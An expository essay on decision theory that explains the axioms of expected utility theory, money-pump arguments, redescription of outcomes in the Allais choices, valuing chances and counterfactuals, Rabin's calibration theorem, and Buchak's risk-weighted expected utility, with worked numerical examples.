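# Extending expected utility theory to agents with non-standard preferences or limited resources

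## What expected utility theory assumes and how it can be extended

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that reflects how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest sum. Economists have also used the theory to predict what people do, though people often depart from it. Philosophers mostly treat it as a norm that an agent's preferences should be consistent with each other, whatever the agent cares about.

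Decision theorists describe an option as a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If the lottery L leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Utility u need not rise in proportion to money. Someone whose whole savings come to $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The theory allows this refusal because losing all of one's savings may be a disaster, and u can reflect that. But it excludes any further caution. Once u includes how much each outcome matters, the agent must value an even chance of utility 10 or 0 the same as a sure 5.

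### The four axioms

An agent's ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine the numbers needed to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first gamble comes out better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, 5 can be replaced with 10, which raises the second average to 5 and makes the second gamble better, even though the agent's ranking of the outcomes is the same.

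Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, got around this by asking how the agent ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then proved a representation theorem, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing some function. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means it is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem assumes four axioms.

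*Completeness* is the assumption that the agent can compare any two options, so that for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. How strong this assumption is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, since the agent must choose something. If a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, the agent may have no such judgment about some pairs, such as teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. An agent that neither prefers one option nor is indifferent has a preferential gap, and a small improvement to one of the options does not make the agent prefer it.

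*Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Under *continuity*, also known as the Archimedean axiom, if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. The agent is indifferent between the middle option and some lottery over the better and worse ones, so no option is infinitely better than another. Many people say that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. But the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

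*Independence.* For any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, leaves their ranking unchanged. People break this axiom more often than any other, for instance in the pairs of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

The theorem runs in both directions. An agent obeys all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. (The proof also assumes a finite number of outcomes, and an agent that treats a lottery over lotteries like the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.)

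### What each axiom contributes to the proof

The proof is constructive, so readers can work through it with actual numbers. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalized it in Lean 4, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and illustrated it with a traveller who prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village.

Completeness and transitivity ensure that the three destinations can be ranked from best to worst. We can assign utility 1 to Paris, the best, and utility 0 to the village, the worst. Continuity then guarantees a probability p at which the traveller is indifferent between Rome for sure and a lottery that gives Paris with probability p and the village otherwise. If p is 0.7, then u(Rome) = 0.7.

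Independence makes it possible to compare other lotteries. Suppose the traveller is offered two of them. The first gives an even chance of Rome or the village, and the second gives a 0.4 chance of Paris, with the village otherwise. Because Rome is as good to the traveller as a 0.7 chance of Paris with the village otherwise, independence allows that lottery to replace Rome in the first offer. The first offer then amounts to a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of Paris, again with the village otherwise. The two offers now differ only in an event of probability 0.05, where the first yields the village and the second yields Paris. Under independence only this difference matters, and the traveller prefers Paris to the village, so the second offer is better. The expected utility formula gives the same ranking, with 0.40 for the second offer and 0.35 for the first.

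Independence also makes the tipping point of 0.7 unique. If a higher chance of Paris is always better, the traveller cannot be indifferent at two different probabilities.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, Paris gets 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1, but the traveller still ranks all lotteries the same way. Only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, so the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

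This construction breaks down in different ways when different axioms fail. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, it may have no best outcome to fix the scale. If there is a preferential gap between Rome and a range of lotteries, Rome has no single utility. If a traveller would never give up Rome for a chance of Paris that carried any risk of the village, Rome has no tipping point. Only a utility of 1 would fit that refusal, but Paris already has utility 1 and the traveller prefers Paris to Rome. If only independence fails, every city may still have a tipping point, but averaging the utilities no longer shows how the traveller values a complicated lottery.

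### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In most decisions, the agent isn't given the probabilities of the outcomes. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge how far to trust them. The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such decisions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his version, an option is an act, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, adding one more egg to an omelet gives a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences over acts obey his axioms behaves as though it maximized expected utility using a utility function and a single probability function. The probabilities are derived from the agent's preferences, so an agent who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks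 heads more likely.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event E fails to happen, the agent's preference between them should depend only on what happens if E occurs. In the table below, an agent who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, because replacing Z with W doesn't change how the two acts differ.

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
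|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

The principle is plausible only when the agent's choice does not affect whether E happens. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat living past eighty as an event unaffected by that decision.

### What the numbers stand for

There is an old disagreement about whether utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) separates this from the question of what counts as evidence of an agent's utilities. Constructivists hold that preferences define the utility function, so there can be no other evidence of it. Their opponents think that an agent might, for example, find out by introspection how much it wants something. A constructivist can still think that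 utility is real. The relevant contrast here is between realists who think utility exists independently of preferences over lotteries and constructivists who think it does not.

The constructivist and the realist can explain the traveller's indifference between Rome and a 0.7 chance of Paris differently, and no single choice distinguishes their accounts. For the constructivist, u(Rome) = 0.7 and there is nothing more to find out. The realist can say that the traveller may want Rome only 0.6 as much as Paris, measured from the village, but accept it in place of a 0.7 chance of Paris because they dislike risk.

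Realists and constructivists about utility have different ideas of what an extension of the theory should preserve. A realist starts from how strongly the agent wants things and asks whether averaging is the right way to combine those strengths with probabilities. If it isn't, the realist can keep the utilities and replace the averaging. A constructivist starts only from preferences, so "the same utilities with a different rule" means little until somebody proves a new representation theorem that extracts those utilities from preferences. Much of the argument over risk, and some of the argument over incomplete preferences, depends on this difference.

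### Three ways to extend the theory

Expected utility theory has three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule that combines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey sorts rival theories by the part they replace or extend. Because a representation theorem connects these parts to the theory's axioms, anyone who rejects a part has to reject an axiom too. In practice, people have tried three ways of handling agents that do not fit the theory.

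Theorists can extend expected utility theory by changing an axiom and seeing what representation of preferences is still possible. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory is a mild case. Jeffrey allowed the probability of a state to depend on the agent's act, as the probability of cancer depends on smoking. He also replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom, under which a prospect that can come true in two ways is never better than the better of them or worse than the worse. As a result, preferences no longer fix the agent's beliefs. The same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely. Dropping completeness has a similar effect on utility. A set of utility functions replaces the single one, and the agent prefers an option only if the functions agree.

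Theorists can also keep the rule of maximizing expected utility largely unchanged and extend the expectation or what it ranges over. For example, they can describe outcomes in more detail to include things like regret, allow utilities that are not ordinary numbers, or add "think for another minute" to the list of options, with a penalty for the time used. This approach is not sharply distinct from changing an axiom, since an outcome with infinite utility violates continuity however it is represented.

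The remaining possibility is to keep expected utility as the ideal and relax what it requires of the agent. The theory never required agents to calculate expected utilities. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes the standard view, on which maximizing expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and a rational agent need only act as if it maximized. A rule of thumb that usually selects the right option therefore already meets part of the theory's requirement. It is harder to say how much of the requirement an agent with little time or memory must meet.

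### What an extension has to get right

An extension of expected utility theory should agree with the original whenever the agent satisfies all the original axioms. This is easy to check when the extension is a formula. For example, Mark Colyvan's rule for infinite gambles compares two acts by taking the difference between their utilities in each state, multiplying it by the state's probability, and adding up the results. With finitely many states, the total equals the expected utility of one act minus that of the other, so the rule always agrees with the original theory.

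An extension of the theory should also still rule out some preferences. If an agent may describe outcomes as finely as it likes, then any set of preferences can pass as maximizing expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that the theory would then be "vacuous or impotent" as a standard. One reply is to accept this and treat expected utility as a way of organizing facts about what an agent believes and wants. That may suit a psychologist, but it is little help to an agent that wants to know whether it is making a mistake.

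A theory can fail in the opposite way, by leaving the agent without guidance. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the agent, and the only rule is to avoid any option that does worse than some alternative on at least one function and better on none. This rule may permit two very different options without telling the agent how to choose between them. Other rules always select an option, such as choosing the one whose lowest expected utility across the functions is highest, but that rule is quite cautious because it ignores everything except the worst case.

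An agent with limited resources may also be unable to use the theory at all. Savage's proof requires preferences over every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. Ten states and ten outcomes already make ten billion acts, and many are absurd, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. The theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. An extension meant for a limited agent must not have a hidden requirement for more computation than the theory it replaces.

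Finally, an agent that follows the theory should not defeat itself over time by making a sequence of choices that is certain to be worse, by its own standards, than another sequence available to it. The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1970s and 1980s that only an expected utility maximizer who also updates its beliefs in the standard way is sure to avoid this. Defenders of nearly every rival theory have had to answer his argument or a similar one, and most of the debate uses money pumps.

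### Money pumps and choosing over time

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with an example set in 1955, involving a professor, a dean and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank matters more to him than the $500 he gives up. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He starts with A. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

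The professor treats each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that knows which offers are coming would see that if it ever held B, it would pay to get A back. The second trade therefore leads to A minus some money, and the agent prefers C to that. So it takes C and stops, and the simple pump fails.

Other pumps work despite this defence. In one, the dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep A and end the meeting. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if he refuses that too, C for free. Refusing all three offers leaves him with A at no cost. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that he would take C over A at the last offer. The middle offer therefore amounts to a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So at the start he is choosing between B and A less $20. If the sum is small enough, he prefers A less $20, and he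 pays for what he already had. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, stress a further advantage of pumps like this one, in which the recommended choice ends the sequence of offers immediately. The argument need not assume that the agent would still trust itself to choose sensibly after making a foolish choice.

The professor's outcome depends on how he makes choices over time, and decision theorists distinguish three approaches. A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will stick to it. A naive professor might plan to keep A without paying, refuse twice, and then take C when the dean offers it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, as the professor did when he reasoned backwards, and it pays the $20. The usual example is Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast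 because he knows he will want to stay with the Sirens once he hears them. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan. A resolute professor who had decided to keep A would turn down C at the end, even though he would prefer it by then, and would keep both A and all his money.

Resoluteness seems to be the best policy here, and defenders of theories that drop independence have relied on it. But it is hard to say what it means for an agent to choose against its own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if keeping to a plan matters to the agent, the way it values outcomes should already reflect this, and it sides with sophisticated choice. This objection is serious, but it rests on the principle that only what is still reachable should count at each point of choice. Anyone who thinks a past decision can itself be a reason will not accept that principle.

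Gustafsson thinks that there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and an argument that falls just short of one against violations of continuity. It does not trouble him that an agent is unlikely to meet anyone offering such trades, because he thinks its rationality should not depend on what it happens to encounter. An engineer might reasonably care more about the odds. It also matters how strong a pump is. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require it to accept every losing step. Weaker pumps only fail to rule those steps out, so the agent may or may not end up poorer. The simplest pump against an agent with a preferential gap is of this weaker kind.

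## Redescribing the outcomes

When an agent's preferences seem to break an axiom, the simplest response is to keep the axioms and describe the outcomes more finely. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris in March and Paris to Rome in August is consistent, because visiting Rome in mild weather and visiting it in extreme heat are different outcomes. Decision theorists have tried the same approach on much harder cases, especially the choices Allais devised to challenge the independence axiom.

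### The Allais choices

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, discuss a version in which a random draw picks one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| L₂ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₄ | $1M | $1M | $1M |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. They will probably win nothing with either L₁ or L₂, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for the bigger prize. They won't accept the same reduction when it turns a guaranteed million into a gamble.

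Preferring L₁ to L₂ means that 0.1u($5M) + 0.9u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0). If we subtract 0.89u($0) from both sides, we get

0.1u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M)

Preferring L₄ to L₃ means that u($1M) is greater than 0.1u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0). If we subtract 0.89u($1M) from both sides, we get

0.11u($1M) > 0.1u($5M) + 0.01u($0)

This reverses the previous inequality, so no utility function fits both preferences, however quickly extra money loses its value. In the table, tickets 12–100 pay the same within each pair, so under independence the agent should ignore them. Without that column, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄.

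Regret is a common explanation of the two preferences. Someone who turns down a guaranteed million and wins nothing will feel worse than someone who loses a long shot, so "nothing" may be two different outcomes. Suppose the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for a million, 1.2 for five million, and −1.5 for nothing with regret. L₁ is then worth 0.12 and L₂ is worth 0.11, while L₃ is worth 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1.5) = 0.995 and L₄ is worth 1. Both preferences now maximize expected utility. Independence no longer requires the choices in the two pairs to match, because ticket 1 pays plain nothing in L₁ but nothing with regret in L₃.

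With these utilities for money, the regret has to be large. L₃ would be worth 1.01 without it, so getting nothing and regretting it must have a utility below −1. The regret must therefore matter more to the agent than the difference between nothing and a million. It can be smaller if the extra four million matter less. For example, if five million has a utility of 1.11, getting nothing and regretting it only needs a utility below −0.1.

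The redescription also has to specify what the agent regrets. Suppose it takes L₁, wins nothing, and learns that ticket 1 came up. L₂ would have paid a million on that ticket, just as L₄ would have done for someone who took L₃. If the agent regrets missing what the same ticket would have paid, the regret is equally strong in both pairs and can't explain why the agent chooses differently in them. The explanation therefore works only if the agent regrets having turned down a guarantee or never learns the ticket number.

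### The danger of excusing everything

The same move can excuse the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. We can say that a full professorship taken instead of an associate one is a different outcome from a full professorship taken instead of an assistant one. If we split all three contracts this way, his three preferences relate six different outcomes, each appearing in only one preference. His preferences then no longer form a cycle, but he has still lost $60 to the dean.

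Redescribing the outcomes can make any agent's choices fit the axioms. If each outcome includes a list of the options the agent could have chosen, choices from different menus never share an outcome, so they can't conflict under the axioms. Philosophers including James Dreier discussed this triviality problem in the 1990s.

John Broome, who defends redescribing the Allais outcomes, proposed in 1991 that an outcome should be split according to a property only if that property can make it rational to value the outcome differently (Bradley and Stefánsson, *Counterfactual Desirability*, 2015). It is reasonable to mind regret, so winning nothing and winning nothing with regret can count as two outcomes. It is hard to see why anyone should value a million more highly when the winning ticket has an even number, so the ticket's number cannot split that outcome. The professor's excuse also fails if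 he cares only about rank and salary, because these are the same whichever contract he turned down.

A drawback of Broome's rule is that someone must decide which preferences are rational before the axioms can be used to test anything, whereas expected utility theory seemed to need only consistency. And if no preference between two outcomes is irrational in itself, the rule permits every way of splitting an outcome into several.

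Pettit, Dreier and others have also discussed how to limit redescription, and some possible limits do not require a standard for which concerns are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an empirical limit, under which we should choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with all of the agent's attitudes. A description that adds a new property for every choice fits perfectly, but is as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

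Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a framework in which agents value options for their properties. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as a contract's salary. Others relate the option to its context, such as being the best-paid contract available, or belong to the context alone, such as whether anyone is watching. A theorist can then state explicitly which properties may count. Allowing only the option's own properties would be too strict, because it would rule out both the professor's excuse and any explanation of the Allais choices that depends on a guaranteed million having been on offer.

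### Preferences over impossible combinations

Broome himself noticed a further problem with refining outcomes in Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every possible act. Some of these acts are contradictory once the descriptions of outcomes mention what else could have happened. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. One possible outcome is that Ann gets the kidney by winning a fair lottery. Savage's theory includes an act that leads to this outcome in every state, but a lottery that Ann wins in every state isn't fair.

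The utilities in the Allais example have the same problem. If getting nothing with regret has a utility of −1.5, the agent should be indifferent between getting nothing for sure and a lottery that gives a 0.6 chance of a million and a 0.4 chance of nothing with regret, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0. But nobody could face this choice. An agent that picks the lottery over getting nothing for sure has not turned down a guaranteed million, so it has no reason for regret. If we add a guaranteed million to the menu, then getting nothing for sure brings regret as well.

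A choice the agent can actually face can still measure the regret. With these utilities, the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed million and a gamble on five million that has about a 7.4% chance of paying nothing. But Savage's theorem guarantees a utility function only for agents that have all the preferences it requires, including those between impossible options. This may not worry a realist about utility, since the agent can mind regret to a definite degree whatever choices it could face. A constructivist, who derives utilities from preferences, needs either another theorem or preferences between impossible options.

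### Valuing what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson avoid the impossible acts by working in Jeffrey's theory, where the agent evaluates propositions and needs no preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the possible worlds w in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × P(w | A)

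The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that when two patients need something like a kidney, tossing a coin for it can seem better than giving it to either of them outright. Expected utility theory can't allow this if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the desirability of the toss is then an average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than both.

So Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactual propositions, which concern what would have happened if something else had been true. In their version of the theory, each basic possibility is a list of worlds, starting with the actual world and followed by the world that would have been actual under each supposition the agent considers. The coin toss then has two possible outcomes. Either the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails, or it lands tails and Ann gets it, but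 Bob would have got it on heads. If the hospital gives Bob the kidney outright, he would have got it however the coin landed. Suppose the hospital assigns a value of 1 to any outcome in which the loser would have won had the coin landed the other way, and 0 to any outcome in which the loser would have lost either way. The toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and an outright gift to either patient is worth 0.

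Bradley and Stefánsson treat the Allais choices in the same way. Winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if a different choice would have guaranteed the agent a win. This improves on adding "regret" to one problem and "fairness" to another, because both now depend on what would have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson also want to explain what makes an outcome fair, which a label alone doesn't do. They admit that their explanation is only partial, since they don't explain why people should care about what would have happened.

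Their theory keeps Jeffrey's axioms, which do not include independence, so their agent maximizes desirability but may not maximize expected utility. To get expected utility back, they would have to add separability and ethical actualism, two assumptions that people often confuse. Under separability, the value of what would happen if the coin landed heads does not depend on what would happen if it landed tails. Under ethical actualism, only what actually happens matters. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a version of independence in 1952 by arguing that heads and tails cannot both come up, so neither result should affect the value of the other. But when the coin lands heads, someone might still be glad that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, no matter who gets it on heads. This person violates ethical actualism by caring about something that did not happen, but still satisfies separability.

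Bradley and Stefánsson also prove that expected utility, as they define it, requires the agent to treat what actually happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize. If it opens one and finds it empty, it should conclude that it would have won by opening the other, which violates this requirement. They conclude that rationality does not require agents to maximize expected utility. A follower of Savage can object that their definition covers coarsely described outcomes, which Savage never meant to include. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a similar requirement applies to fully described outcomes and is implausible there too.

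### Valuing chances

Sometimes an agent seems to care about the chance itself. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, imagine a driver who gets home and finds that a wheel was about to come off on the motorway. On the standard view, once the driver knows there was no accident, the risk no longer matters. They call this chance neutrality. If Ch is the proposition that the outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ have chances α₁, …, αₙ, and V measures desirability, then chance neutrality means that

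V(Ch and Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ)

They connect it to two other principles, David Lewis's Principal Principle and Linearity. Under the Principal Principle, an agent who knows the chance of something should believe it to the same degree, so P(Aᵢ | Ch) = αᵢ. This doesn't apply to agents with information that goes beyond the chances, such as a reliable tip about how the coin will land. Linearity is the expected utility formula for lotteries, with V in place of u.

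Chance neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply linearity. By Jeffrey's formula, the value of Ch is the sum of V(Ch and Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | Ch) over all the outcomes. We can replace V(Ch and Aᵢ) with V(Aᵢ) by chance neutrality, and P(Aᵢ | Ch) with αᵢ by the Principal Principle, which gives linearity. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but deny that rationality requires linearity, so they must also deny that it requires chance neutrality.

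Stefánsson and Bradley offer a mountaineer as a counterexample to chance neutrality. She does not want to die, but she thinks a climb is worth little unless it carries some risk of death. She would value a simulated climb much less, even if it were just as exciting, so a desire for excitement does not fully explain her preference. Describing the risky mountain as "worthwhile" and the safe one as "worthless" formally preserves chance neutrality, but only the risk distinguishes the two descriptions, so she still cares about chances. They prefer to include the chances explicitly in the outcomes.

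Someone who values chances can make the Allais choices for reasons other than regret, because they can care more about cutting the chance of getting nothing from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that each further increase in the chance of a good is worth less than the last. He uses this to explain why many people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. But explaining the Allais choices requires the opposite pattern, in which the last step to certainty is worth the most. If a theory allows both patterns, we need independent evidence about which one a given agent has. Without it, the worry about triviality returns.

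### What the theory still forbids

An agent can be inconsistent even when outcomes include counterfactuals and chances. The hospital can consistently prefer a coin toss to giving the kidney to either patient outright. But it cannot consistently prefer the toss to both of its possible results, Bob winning fairly and Ann winning fairly, because that would violate Jeffrey's averaging axiom. The approach also requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, so it does not help an agent that has preferential gaps or ranks some goods infinitely above others.

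Known chances also limit which preferences are rational. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine Alice, who cares only about money and can choose, at no cost, either a 0.3 chance or a 0.2 chance of winning $100. She would be irrational to choose the 0.2 chance. This follows from a general principle, stochastic dominance, which says that an agent should not prefer one lottery to another that gives at least as high a chance of getting each outcome or something better. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley derives stochastic dominance and a version of the Principal Principle from a simpler rule. When two acts have the same two possible outcomes, the agent should choose the one that makes the better outcome more likely.

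The mountaineer seems to break this rule, since she prefers a climb she might not survive to a perfectly safe one. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the risk is part of what she wants, so the two climbs have different outcomes. This is fair, but Alice could say the same if she claimed to enjoy winning against longer odds. Stochastic dominance therefore restricts an agent only once we know what it cares about.

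### Explaining or relabelling

A redescription explains a preference only if we can identify the new feature without mentioning that preference. "The agent turned down a guaranteed million" and "the loser would have won on tails" pass this test, but "the kind of nothing that this agent dislikes more" does not. An outcome could also include the time an agent spends thinking, which passes easily because we can measure it with a clock.

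We should then measure the feature's utility in some choices and use it to predict others. As Stefánsson and Bradley point out, utilities can guide choices only if they exist before those choices. In the Allais case, we can find the utility of five million from long shots, where the agent has no guarantee to turn down. If the agent is indifferent between a 10% chance of five million and a 12% chance of one million, that utility is 1.2. We can then find the utility of nothing with regret by asking how large a risk of getting nothing the agent would accept to trade a guaranteed million for a chance at five million. If the most they would accept is about 7.4%, the utility is −1.5, and we can predict that the agent will choose L₄ over L₃.

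This still doesn't show that the penalty is regret, but we can test whether it is. With the same utilities, L₃ is worth 1.01 to an agent that receives it without being offered a guaranteed million. A choice between L₃ and L₄ is worth only 1, because the agent will take the million. If regret explains its preferences, the agent should prefer to receive L₃ without the offer. If it would rather have the offer, something other than regret is making it avoid L₃. It may dislike risk, which Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility represents by changing how the agent combines utilities and probabilities.

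Passing these tests shows that a feature matters to the agent, but we still need a standard like Broome's to judge whether it should. If the professor's other choices confirmed that he valued the same job differently depending on which contract he had turned down, redescription would explain his preferences, but we could still ask him why he cares about the contract he turned down.

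## Agents who care about risk itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two reasons for avoiding risk, using the example of two people who each prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup, so further cups add less utility and the gamble offers nothing better than the guaranteed cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but would only give up a guaranteed cup for the chance of something much better. This person cares about how good or bad a gamble's possible results are relative to each other, an attitude that philosophers call global sensitivity.

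Expected utility theory has only the utility function to represent both attitudes to outcomes and attitudes to risk. If no coffee has a utility of 0 and one cup has a utility of 1, anyone who prefers a sure cup to a coin flip between two cups and none must give two cups a utility below 2. This is right for the sated drinker, but the cautious drinker would object that two cups are worth twice as much to them as one. A constructivist can answer that the cautious drinker is wrong about their utilities. But this answer only works if some utility function fits all of the drinker's preferences, and none does if their caution leads them to make the Allais choices.

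### Rabin's calibration theorem

Using the utility function to explain caution about small gambles implies strangely extreme caution about large ones, as Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose an agent would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If it maximizes expected utility, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

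We can derive this result from the refusals and the assumption that an extra dollar is never worth more to a richer agent than to a poorer one. Let V be the utility the agent would lose if it lost $100 now. Since it refuses the gamble, winning $110 adds at most V. If it had already won $110, it would still refuse, so a second $110 adds at most as much as the agent would lose by giving back $100. That $100 is the last part of the $110 it has just won, so it is worth at most 10/11 of V. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the one before, and all possible winnings together are worth at most

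V + (10/11)V + (10/11)²V + … = 11V

Losses become more costly as they add up. The first $100 costs V and the second costs at least V. An agent that had lost $200 would still refuse the gamble, so losing another $100 must cost at least as much as winning $110 would add. Those dollars are worth at least as much, on average, as the first $100 it lost, so the third $100 costs at least 1.1V, and so does the fourth. The fifth and sixth cost at least 1.21V each. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

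2(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴)V ≈ 12.2V

No prize is worth more than 11V, so the agent must refuse.

The derivation assumes that utility depends on total wealth. According to Schechter's empirical paper *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), which has the same main title as Rabin's, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the problem disappears if utility depends on income instead. Such an agent values gains and losses rather than final wealth, so ending up with $10,000 can be good or bad depending on how much it started with. This is another way of redescribing outcomes, and we would still need a reason why the starting point should matter.

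### Weighting benefits by their probability

Allais wanted to keep expected utility and add a term for how spread out the possible results are. The simplest version, which only subtracts a penalty for spread, goes wrong quickly. Suppose the penalty is half the standard deviation. A free ticket with a 1% chance of a prize worth 100 has an expected utility of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the agent would value it at about −4 and turn it down. (Allais's own formula also took account of skewness, which can offset the penalty.)

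Rank-dependent theories avoid this mistake. In these theories, the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and how it ranks among the possible outcomes. John Quiggin proposed one such theory, anticipated utility, in 1982 to describe how people choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defended risk-weighted expected utility as an account of how agents may rationally choose. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the two theories are formally identical.

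To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery, we order its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. We then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting that improvement or something better:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

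Here r is the agent's risk function, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. An agent that avoids risk has a convex risk function, such as r(p) = p², under which a benefit with probability 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4. An agent with this function values a gamble as if it would play it twice, independently, and keep the worse result. If the cautious drinker has this risk function, an even chance of two cups or none is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to them, while one cup for certain is worth 1.

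Buchak argues that means-ends reasoning requires an agent to count any improvement in a possible outcome in an option's favour, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability. If r always increases with p, the agent satisfies stochastic dominance and never turns down the free ticket. Easwaran generalizes the theory by allowing infinite weights. An agent can then give the worst possible outcome priority over all others and still satisfy stochastic dominance, whereas an agent that looks only at the worst outcome may ignore an improvement elsewhere.

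The theory would be of little use to a constructivist if we could not tell from an agent's preferences which attitude the agent had. Suppose the sated drinker enjoys a second cup a little, so that none, one and two cups have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.41. The cautious drinker has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the risk function r(p) = p². Both will give up a sure cup for a chance of two cups if that chance is above about 71%. Lotteries that pay one cup or nothing, or two cups or nothing, can't separate the drinkers, because the cautious drinker's value for each lottery is the square of the sated drinker's, so both rank the lotteries the same way.

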